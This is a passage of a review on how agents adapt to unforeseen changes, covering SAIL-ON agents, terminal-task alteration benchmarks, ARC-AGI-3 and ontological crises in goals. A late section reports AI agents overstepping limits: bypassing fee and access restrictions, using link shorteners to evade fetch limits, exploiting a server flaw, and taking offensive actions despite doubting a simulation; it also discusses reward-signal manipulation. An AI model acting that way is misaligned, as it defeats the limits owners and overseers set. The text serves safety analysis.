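Both ratios can be misleading. A pair of agents that win 2 per cent and 1 per cent of their games has the same improvement share as a pair that win 60 per cent and 30 per cent. A reaction ratio near 1 could mean that the agent recovered quickly, that the change was harmless, or that the agent was better than the baseline all along.

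### How HYDRA repairs its model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its world. Its designers write the model in a planning language that covers the agent's actions, sudden events such as collisions, and continuous processes such as falling. One of its tasks is CartPole++, a version of the cart-and-pole game in which the agent can push the cart in four directions and must keep the pole upright for 200 steps. HYDRA works in a loop:

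1. It uses the model to find a plan, and predicts where the cart and pole will be at each step.
2. It carries out the plan, records what happens, and calculates how far the record departs from the prediction.
3. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it searches for a small change to the model that would have predicted the record.
4. It plans the next game with the repaired model.

The gap is an average over the steps of the plan, in which later steps count for less because small measurement errors build up over time. If *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and observed positions at step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the score for a plan of *n* steps is:

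*C* = (1/*n*) × sum of γⁱ*d*ᵢ

Suppose a delivery robot expects to have travelled 1, 2 and 3 metres after three successive seconds, but has actually travelled 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. The gaps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. With γ at 0.9, the score is (0.18 + 0.324 + 0.437)/3, or about 0.31. HYDRA would then rerun the same plan in altered versions of its model. A version with a motor 10 per cent weaker might predict 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 metres, which halves the score. Weakening the motor by another 10 percentage points would bring the score to zero, and the search would stop. But a version with wheels 20 per cent smaller might fit the record just as well. The search favours repairs with fewer steps, which doesn't help when two repairs are equally simple. The robot may then need more journeys to tell them apart.

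In one experiment, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after seven games. HYDRA's success fell to about 40 per cent of the maximum, then returned to about 100 per cent in as few as six games. One repair it found raised its figure for the cart's mass from 1 to 10, the correct value. The full search took 19 seconds on a laptop, and a version that altered only one quantity at a time took 1.34 seconds. A reinforcement learning agent's success fell to about 20 per cent and had reached only about 40 per cent after 300 more games.

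HYDRA balanced the pole nearly as well when gravity doubled, because its plans still worked without repair. At about eight times normal gravity, balancing the pole was impossible, but HYDRA kept trying repairs that couldn't help. In a clone of the game Angry Birds, where the agent fires birds at pigs with a slingshot, stronger gravity made the shots fall short. HYDRA recovered there too, but it took up to 21 games, and the number varied a lot between trials.

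HYDRA also took advantage of a helpful change. In a Minecraft task that requires gathering materials to make a pogo stick, trees began to yield more wood. HYDRA corrected its model after a single game and could then plan to cut fewer trees.

These recoveries are impressive, but the changes weren't hidden from HYDRA's designers. Mohan and colleagues used published changes that they expected HYDRA to handle, and they chose which quantities the search could alter. HYDRA could detect that the cart was heavier because the cart's mass was one of those quantities, along with pole length, gravity and a few others. It could not add a new cause, such as a magnet under the track, and could at best approximate its effect by adjusting the quantities it had. The designers had foreseen that HYDRA's value for the cart's mass might be wrong, though not by how much.

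### When the old action stops working

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues built an agent for the same pogo-stick task, and it can do more than correct numbers (*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*). It combines a planner, which uses written facts and rules, with neural networks that check for unusual images and unusual behaviour by other characters. The planner has a description of each action that lists what must be true before it and what should be true afterwards. If an action has an unexpected effect, the agent rewrites the description and plans again.

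If the action has no effect, the agent can try it again, look for a condition it might have missed, or try related actions. For example, when trees no longer break by hand, it may try holding a tool, because other materials already require one. As a last resort, it uses reinforcement learning to find a new way to reach a state from which the planner can complete the task.

After one change, the agent could no longer collect rubber from a tap on a tree and had to break the tap to get it. It usually gave up, because its programmers had limited its search for related actions to keep the search short, and breaking the tap fell outside that limit. It succeeded only when a rival happened to chop down the tree. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, and unexpectedly found rubber in its inventory.

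In another change, birch trees gave no rubber but oaks still did. Without reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded when its planner happened to pick an oak, but when the planner picked a birch, the agent tried a few remedies and gave up. The reinforcement learner solved this by cutting down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from. This works in a game that starts afresh each time, but it would be unacceptable for a delivery robot to destroy street furniture that confused it.

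The full evaluation had 288 changes, each with three series of 50 games. The table gives results for four versions of the agent, in per cent.

| Version of the agent | Correctly detected | False alarm | Reaction ratio | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and rules | 83.3 | 3.2 | 73.5 | 64.4 |
| With a model of other characters | 86.1 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 64.0 |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 2.3 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
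| With both | 88.7 | 1.6 | 68.1 | 61.9 |

The version with both additions detected changes best but recovered worst. Goel and colleagues think the additions interfered with each other. When the learner experimented, other characters reacted, and the model of those characters flagged their behaviour as new. The agent then investigated changes it had caused itself. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

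These totals are weak evidence of how well the agent handles hidden changes, because the builders knew 216 of the 288 changes while they were developing it. An overall success rate of 64.4 per cent is possible whether the agent won all or none of the games with the 72 concealed changes.

Goel and colleagues did separate the two for their image detector. With an alarm threshold set using changes they knew about, it flagged 66.5 per cent of altered games and 19.4 per cent of unaltered ones. On a concealed set made by another team, it flagged 84.9 per cent of altered games and 29.5 per cent of unaltered ones. The hidden changes were apparently easier to see, and the unaltered games contained views unlike those used to set the threshold. A threshold set using known changes may therefore give a quite different rate of false alarms elsewhere.

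### Rewriting rules and measuring surprise

Coltrane, another SAIL-ON agent, also makes the smallest change to its model that explains what it has seen. According to Holder and colleagues' overview, it does this by *program synthesis*, searching for pieces of code that fit the observations and weighing them by probability. It then looks for new rules of thumb for planning in the changed world, since the old ones may no longer work even if the model is correct. If Monopoly suddenly used three dice, a player would need to reconsider which properties were worth buying. Coltrane's builders demonstrated it on several changes to Monopoly and to VizDoom, a first-person shooting game.

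Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, applied OTACON to a task in which the system can only observe. It uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise what a person at home is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. OTACON first learns how likely different sensor readings are in normal life. It then gives each new reading *x* a *surprisal* of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability its model assigned to that reading. With natural logarithms, a reading with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

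A single high score may come from one unusual moment, so a second program checks for a lasting shift in the scores and estimates when it began. If recognition has become less accurate, OTACON drops the training data from before that date and retrains on later data.

The agent's builders learned what the changes were only after the evaluation ended. Each trial covered 200 simulated days based on records from four real homes, with a change between day 30 and day 50. There were eight types of change and 90 trials of each. In some trials visitors came to stay, and in others all the sensors in one room stopped working. In another type, the resident pretended to leave the house so that a carer would think they were going for more walks, as elderly residents had really done.

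OTACON beat a standard activity classifier on all eight types of change, and in some cases it did better than it had before the change. This is better evidence about hidden changes than HYDRA's results or Goel and colleagues' totals. But OTACON's classifier had received extra tuning and sometimes outperformed the standard one before the change. Both of SAIL-ON's ratios compare an agent with the baseline, so some of that earlier advantage can appear as adaptation. The tests also included no new activities, so OTACON never had to add a category.

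### Do people adapt better?

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared agents with human players in the Angry Birds clone. They combined five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, with eight changes. One change turned gravity upside down, and another made round wooden objects repel each other and attract everything else. In all 40 combinations, the solution to the normal task no longer works after the change.

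People did far better than any of the 11 agents, and the agents that did adapt usually took longer than people. Some agents that were good at the normal game did much worse after a change. The seven learning agents did worse than people even though the experimenters told them when the change happened, so a failure to notice it can't explain their results.

However, the comparison reflects prior knowledge as well as skill at adapting. Human players have handled magnets and know what a strong wind does, so the changes were partly familiar to them. The agents had much less relevant knowledge. Most were hand-written programs or reinforcement learners, so their results are a poor guide to what agents built on language models can do.

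### Does noticing the change help?

Holder and colleagues conclude from SAIL-ON that recovery does not directly depend on accurate detection. For example, Goel and colleagues' basic agent correctly detected only 61.1 per cent of trials in which another character's actions changed, yet it won 94.4 per cent of the games after those changes. For changes to the general environment, such as wind, it correctly detected 92.2 per cent of trials but won only 41.1 per cent of games.

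One of its successes was accidental. A rival began mining diamonds early, which could have left none for the agent. The basic agent didn't detect the change, but it still got enough diamonds because its planner happened to put them first. HYDRA had similar luck with an orange bird, which it mistook for a familiar red one. This is the same mistake as classifying a Onewheel rider as a pedestrian, but HYDRA could still play the game.

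Detecting a change matters more when reporting it gets the system information it needs to adapt. In the smart-home tests, the system received feedback on whether its classifications were right only after it reported a change, so if it didn't report one, it didn't get the labels it needed for retraining.

Describing the change didn't much improve adaptation either. In the last phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to classify changes into the programme's eight types. These types are probably too general to be useful, because a label like "environment" doesn't indicate how an agent should respond. HYDRA's repairs also describe the change, but in a form its planner can use immediately, such as "the cart's mass has risen by 9".

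Third, agents that act have an advantage over systems that only perceive, because they can seek out evidence instead of waiting for it to turn up or for somebody to supply it. When HYDRA sees an unknown object in Angry Birds, it fires a bird at the object. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a rival became willing to trade but otherwise behaved as usual. The neural network that watched other characters never detected this change, because the only way to find out was to approach the rival.

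Experiments take time away from the task, though, and can do damage. Goel and colleagues warn that when actions are irreversible, their learner might eliminate every remaining way to succeed while exploring. In these tests, a new game always followed, but a delivery robot could not safely identify an unfamiliar object by driving into it.

### How open were these worlds?

The firewall hid individual changes, but the builders knew a good deal about what to expect. The two sides shared the list of eight types, and the agents' sensors and available actions were fixed. In HYDRA's experiments, each trial had only one change, which was permanent and came between games. An agent can take advantage of these restrictions. For example, HYDRA's faster search assumes that a single quantity has changed, which would be riskier on a street where roadworks, bad weather and a new traffic rule may arrive in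 the same week.

The games also supplied information that an agent would otherwise have to perceive for itself. In the pogo-stick task, each object has a label giving its type, so HYDRA can spot a new kind of object by checking the label against a list. Cameras don't provide such labels. Goel and colleagues also tested a version of their agent that reported changes from images alone. It correctly detected changes in 56.6 per cent of trials and raised false alarms in 34.1 per cent.

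Even with labels, an agent that detects something new may not be able to adapt to it. Goel and colleagues say that their agent can't handle new ontological categories, and HYDRA can flag an unknown object but can't yet learn a model of how it behaves. The results therefore support only the conclusion that agents can recover quickly from some changes they weren't told about, mainly when they already have the concepts needed to describe the change or happen to find an action that still works.

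The agents' goals also stayed the same. In HYDRA's three games, a program could always check whether the pole was upright or the pogo stick existed. HYDRA and OTACON both treat a drop in performance as a sign that something is wrong, which works only while the score still measures what their designers care about.

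## How well do language-model agents adapt when their environment changes?

SAIL-ON's agents mostly adapted by revising models and rules that their designers had set up for that purpose. An agent built on a large language model usually has no explicit model of its surroundings to revise. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, then writes commands and reads the computer's replies until it judges the task finished. Its network normally doesn't change during the task, so whatever it learns is in the text of that exchange and any notes it saves.

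The great advantage of language-model agents over HYDRA, which could adjust only the quantities its designers had chosen, is broad prior knowledge. A model that receives the message "permission denied" was probably trained on thousands of discussions of that message and how people dealt with it. Many changes that its developers never considered will therefore resemble something in its training data.

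The drawback is that nobody has written down the agent's assumptions. When it saves a report in a folder, it assumes the folder accepts new files, but its program doesn't state this, so its makers can't check the assumption or search for a replacement the way HYDRA does. Trying to list every such assumption in advance runs into the problem McCarthy illustrated with his rowing boat, which is that the list can always be extended.

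### Breaking what a successful run relied on

Researchers can still find some of these assumptions by studying a run that worked. *When Successful Strategies Fail* introduces AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection, which does this automatically for agents that work in a computer terminal. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 plays every part in the procedure:

1. It attempts a task eight times. AGNI drops the task unless at least one attempt succeeds.
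2. It reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instruction never promised.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, or how the environment responds.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution. AGNI keeps the result only if the new solution works and the old one fails.
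5. It attempts the altered task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and the successful ones must have dealt with the change instead of cheating.

For example, if a successful run saved its output in a folder called "workspace", the altered version might make that folder read-only. The instruction and the grading program stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The *adaptation gap* is the agent's success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on the altered ones.

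The researchers tested seven models, with five attempts at each task. On 140 pairs of tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, average success fell from 84.1 per cent on the original tasks to 53.4 per cent on the altered ones. It also fell on two other collections, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on TB-Lite and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the results for Endless Terminals. Its last column gives success on altered tasks as a percentage of success on the originals.

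| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 66 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 37 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 37 |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. After the changes, GPT-5.4-mini fell from second to fourth, and GPT-OSS-120B fell behind Grok-4.20. A company that chose its agent by an ordinary benchmark score could easily pick the one that copes worse when something changes.

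Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when models start from different success rates, because a model that rarely succeeds cannot drop by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3. But Mistral-Large-3 started at only 21.1 per cent, so it lost about two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than two fifths.

The size of the average gap also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only changes that broke the old reference solution, and they balanced the test sets by difficulty, so a 30-point gap doesn't mean that real software updates will cause a 30-point drop. The seven models ran into the altered component in at least 90 per cent of attempts and rarely succeeded by avoiding it, so the changes didn't affect only GPT-5.5's way of working.

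### From noticing a change to doing something about it

In another test, the researchers added an exact description of the change to the instruction, but no advice on how to handle it. On average, this recovered 71.7 per cent of the drop in success rate, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. For example, a model whose success rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent and then rose to 71 per cent would have recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70 per cent.

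Describing a change had helped little in SAIL-ON, where the descriptions were broad types such as "environment". An agent can act on a more specific warning, such as "The workspace folder is read-only". But the warning also came before the agent had made any plans, so it had none to abandon. The recovered share therefore reflects both knowing about the change and not having to change course.

Many agents notice that something is wrong, but they differ in how often they identify the cause and revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6 per cent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0 per cent. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 per cent and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, whereas Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3 and 47.1 per cent. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had just failed. A judge built on GPT-5.5 scored recognition, diagnosis and revision,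 so it may have favoured its own model, but GPT-5.5 also had the higher success rate.

More reasoning between commands helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 per cent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and its success rate was about four percentage points lower at high effort.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure when the surprise was helpful. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, for instance in a file called "solution.sh", and measured how often the agent saw that the solution was there and how often it opened or used it.

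| Benchmark | Kind of task | Attempts that saw the solution (%) | Attempts that opened or used it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Varied terminal work | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | Email, notes, calendars | over 90 | at most 6.3 |

In 97.5 per cent of attempts at AppWorld tasks, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.5 per cent of attempts. Engländer and colleagues say that such agents lack *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

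One objection is that a well-behaved agent should leave a leaked answer alone. Using someone's answer file is close to cheating, and AGNI excluded tasks on which the solver was caught cheating. The objection is hard to rule out, but if the agents had been holding back on principle, more reasoning should have made them hold back more. Instead, among the Terminal-Bench attempts in which GPT-OSS-120B saw the solution, it opened or used it in 18 per cent at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort.

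Habit seems a better explanation for at least part of the result. When the researchers gave agents a dedicated file-editing tool as well as a command line, the agents completed more tasks but investigated the solution less often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they look around. Training on a narrow set of tasks had a related effect, making a model better at its usual approach but less likely to try a different one. A model trained on AppWorld's own tasks solved 44.2 per cent of them on a single attempt, against 34.5 per cent for a version of the same model trained on more varied terminal work. With ten attempts per task, however, the narrowly trained model solved 65.8 per cent and the other solved 69.0 per cent.

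### Does training on altered tasks teach adaptation?

AGNI can also produce training material. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. In some versions, half of these were AGNI's altered tasks. All the test tasks were new to the model.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20 |
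| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20 |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49 |
| Half altered, each with its original | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49 |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59 |

Ordinary training widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but it raised success on both kinds of task in about the same proportion. The last column shows that the model kept about a fifth of its success on altered tasks both before and after training, so by that measure it was about as brittle as before. Another training method, ECHO, which its developers present as a way for terminal agents to learn world models, did better without training on any altered tasks. It raised success to 26.3 per cent on altered tasks and 68.7 per cent on the originals.

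Including altered tasks in training raised success on them from 11.1 to 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss of success on the original tasks. In one version, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards based on these labels helped little, and one such scheme reduced success on altered tasks to 25.1 per cent.

This probably does not amount to general adaptability. The test tasks were new, but their alterations came from the same procedure as the training alterations and fell into the same four categories. The kinds of change were therefore largely foreseen, much like LIBERO-Plus's camera angles for a robot that had trained on them. Success on altered TB-Lite tasks rose only from 2.7 per cent to 4.1 or 5.0, and AGNI had made those alterations too. A stricter experiment would leave one of the four categories out of training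 and test the model only on that one.

Still, AGNI derived each of the 4,000 alterations from something an actual run had relied on, so no engineer had to think of them one by one. This widens the set of foreseen changes better than asking a team to brainstorm. The gain from labelling actions also suggests a general skill more strongly, since "diagnose" and "revise" don't refer to any particular kind of change. But every test involved a single change to a fairly short task.

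### Games with no instructions

A harder test of prior knowledge is to put an agent in an environment that its knowledge barely covers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out both the rules and the objective by acting. Players score higher if they finish in fewer actions. Members of the public can solve all the games.

In the spring of 2026, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. In one common failure, which ARC Prize named "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model correctly identified what an action had done but was wrong about how the game worked. GPT-5.5 was also among the best models in the AGNI tests, so its skill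 at handling altered terminals must have depended a lot on its familiarity with ordinary ones.

Results were very different by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports December scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 per cent with preserved reasoning and 70.3 per cent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard set-up, at 81.2 per cent.

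Memory accounts for much of the difference between set-ups. An agent that loses track of what it has ruled out will keep testing the same wrong ideas, however capable the underlying model is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the benefit of memory for the earlier GPT-5.6, using settings that retain past reasoning and condense long histories. For GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, preserving its reasoning raised the score from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent.

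The agents now follow a loop similar to HYDRA's, but they write the world model themselves. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and mechanisms. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote simulators and planners for individual games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a smaller open model that records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The agent scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

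This is hard to reconcile with *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper from November arguing that current agents only vary how they sample from a fixed distribution and do not update a predictive model through interaction. Frieder's agent keeps a model of the game in its files, improves it by experiment and uses it to choose actions, although the network's weights stay fixed during play. It therefore meets most of the paper's criteria for a curious agent. Storing the model in files rather than weights matters mainly after play, because what the agent has learned is lost if nobody keeps the files.

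The main difficulty for agents in such games may be discovering the rules rather than acting on them. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses text games with undisclosed rules, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all but one of them when given the rules. This resembles AGNI's disclosure result.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the best agents can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. The scores are weaker evidence that agents can handle unanticipated change, because a player who starts without instructions knows there are rules to discover. An agent doing a routine job must first suspect that a rule it has always relied on no longer holds. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. Models newer than GPT-5.5 probably also have smaller adaptation gaps on AGNI's tasks, but we can't infer how much smaller from ARC-AGI-3 scores.

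### When the obstacle was there for a reason

Better adaptation isn't always safer. In the read-only folder example, *When Successful Strategies Fail* suggests that the agent could adapt by restoring write access and then finishing the task. This is sensible if the setting was an accident, but it would be a violation if an administrator had locked the folder to protect records during an audit. The error message may be identical in both cases, so the agent faces the same two-world problem as with the give-way rule, although here it can usually stop and ask.

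Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of agents that did not stop when they should have. Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

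When the usual route was closed, these agents found another that led to the same result, which would earn credit on a test of adaptation. But they handled the meaning of the obstacle badly. Unlike a missing file, a fee or an access limit reflects what somebody doesn't want the agent to do.

An agent can also recognise that a safety-relevant assumption is doubtful and carry on anyway. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

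Training on altered tasks could make this worse. AGNI keeps a task only if it remains solvable, and the grader counts giving up as failure. A model trained on thousands of such tasks never encounters one where it should stop, so it may learn that every obstacle can be bypassed. The researchers reject tasks on which they observe cheating, but acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by taking harmful actions or breaking operational rules. They propose using the same method to build environments with planted temptations, to test whether agents respect access boundaries.

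## What happens to a system's goal when its picture of the world changes?

The agents in these tests had goals that a program could check. But a goal is always stated in terms of some ontology, and no ontology has a category for everything a system may encounter. When the world changes, or when a system replaces its model with a better one, the terms of the goal may no longer fit the world or the new model.

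Carrying a goal over to a new picture of the world can go wrong in three ways. First, the system may be unable to tell what its goal now refers to. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to leave each parcel within a metre of the customer's door. If an apartment block replaces its separate front doors with one shared lobby, the robot's new map contains no "customer's door", so the robot can't work out whether a parcel is within a metre of it.

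The usual signs of success may also stop occurring together. In all the delivery robot's past deliveries, the parcel ended up near the door, stayed dry and reached the customer by evening. When a household robot stores a parcel in the basement, the parcel stays dry and reaches the customer but never gets near the door. Even if the delivery robot knows exactly where the parcel is, it may still have several reasonable interpretations of "delivered".

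The system may instead have learned the wrong goal from the start. Suppose every customer in training lived at the end of a path, and the robot learned to leave parcels at the ends of paths. Its deliveries would look perfect until it had a customer who lived halfway along one. The robot would then be competently pursuing a different goal from the one everyone agrees it should have.

### A corridor with one square too many

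In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) studied how a goal can stop referring to anything clearly defined. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has no obvious way to judge whether a state is good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

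A much smaller example shows how an agent might handle one. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which scores each state. The old function covers four squares, so the agent needs a map φ that translates each new square into old ones. The translation can be uncertain, in which case φ gives a probability for each old square. The value of a new square *j* is then an average of the old values:

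new value of *j* = sum over old squares *i* of φ(*i*, *j*) × old value of *i*

To find φ, de Blanc also fits a second map that translates in the other direction, and requires each model to simulate the other. The agent translates a new square into old ones, works out in the old model what a step to the right would do, and translates the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold for steps to the left, for simulating the old model with the new one, and for what the agent expects to see. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The best result from ten runs was this φ, in which each column shows what one new square translates into:

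| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a goal gives 1 to a single old square and 0 to the others, its new values are that square's row. For the goal "stand at the right end", this is the bottom row, which gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, so the goal is still to stand at the right end.

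"Stand in the second square" does less well. The new second square gets 1, but the new third square gets 0.503. An agent with this goal would still go to the second square if it could get there reliably. But suppose the floor is damaged, and an attempt to reach the second square from the third succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck at an end. Trying is then worth 0.5, slightly less than the 0.503 for staying put, so the agent stays in the third square even though its original goal was to stand in the second.

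The goal "stand in the third square" becomes mainly "stand in the fourth square", as if the designers had counted from the right. They may have done so, but the old model contains no information about which end they counted from.

The goals that carry over intact are the ones the agent can check by observation. The goal "stand at neither end" also carries over almost perfectly, because the two middle rows add up to about 1 for each of the three new middle squares.

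The new third square is difficult because nothing in the old model behaves like it. A step to the right from there should lead to the new fourth square, but when simulated through the old model, it leads there with a probability of only 36 per cent, and to the fifth square with 50 per cent. De Blanc's observation that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting point holds for the squares at the ends, but the new third square comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

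### Can an agent avoid the crisis?

An agent with a fixed prior only moves probability between hypotheses it had from the beginning. It never abandons its ontology, so it never has to translate its goal. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains why this doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclear physics build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. Carbon atoms are basic objects in its model, and its utility function counts those bonded to four other carbon atoms. Every hypothesis in its prior describes a world made of classical atoms, so the agent can't switch to quantum physics when it sees the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows.

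The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this imaginary computer. Its goal is still well defined but no longer has anything to do with real diamonds. According to the article, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed in quarks but didn't care about anything made of them.

Designers can also state the goal in terms of observations, which keep the same format whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. But people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. The agent may also manipulate whatever produces the signal. For instance, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can arrange for something to hold pictures in front of its webcam. The delivery robot's goal has this weakness too, since the robot could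 photograph a parcel at the door and then drive off with it. The approach may still be worthwhile for a simple machine that can't interfere with its own sensors.

A more basic objection is that the fitted map preserves structure, which may not be what people cared about. Suppose the designers wanted the agent in the second square because the only charging socket is there, and neither model includes sockets. The map gives the new third square half the credit even though the agent can't charge there. A better search wouldn't correct this, because the reason for the goal isn't in either model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only when the models have a finite number of states and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

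### Which parts of the old goal should survive?

*Ontology identification* calls the general task *utility rebinding*, and says nobody has a formula for it that would give common-sense results. People would expect a sensible diamond-maker that learns nuclear physics to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. But once it knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

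The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzee brains have mostly the same parts as human brains, but smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for recursive language. Someone could know all of this and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees. Redefining a valued category in terms of its parts therefore settles moral questions that never arose while the category seemed indivisible, and that better science alone can't settle.

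*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related doubt about learning the translation from data. Suppose a system learned the right translation from a narrow set of factual questions and answers. If the translation depends on human values, the system must have got information about those values from somewhere other than the answers. That information could come from assumptions built into the learning method, but then the designers have to get those assumptions right.

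Some versions of the problem are easier than others. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems that need different methods. One group involves changes in granularity, where the new model is finer or coarser than the old one. A robot that switches from a map in metres to one in centimetres can carry its goal over with little difficulty.

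*Ontology identification* suggests limiting the agent to models whose categories people can find and read, such as causal networks. The goal could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, rather than the pictures themselves. This might fail if the network's best explanation is a simulation of some other, unreadable program. The agent could instead ask the programmers, but it would have to recognise them in its new ontology too.

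More recent formal work sometimes assumes that the translation de Blanc was trying to construct already exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for example, analyses several methods of supervising AI on the assumption that a linear map, which is a set of weighted sums, turns the AI's internal features into the human's. If that is true of real networks, translation is fairly easy.

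### When must two models share a concept?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation must exist. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. The observations might be how wet two distant streets are in the morning. Alice explains them by whether it rained overnight. Bob has no variable for rain and tracks water droplets instead.

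Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could work out hers. She knows only that Bob's variables fully explain the connection between the streets. She can be sure exactly when her own variable meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once you know whether it rained, the state of one street tells you nothing more about the other.
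- *Redundancy:* either street alone is enough to tell you whether it rained.

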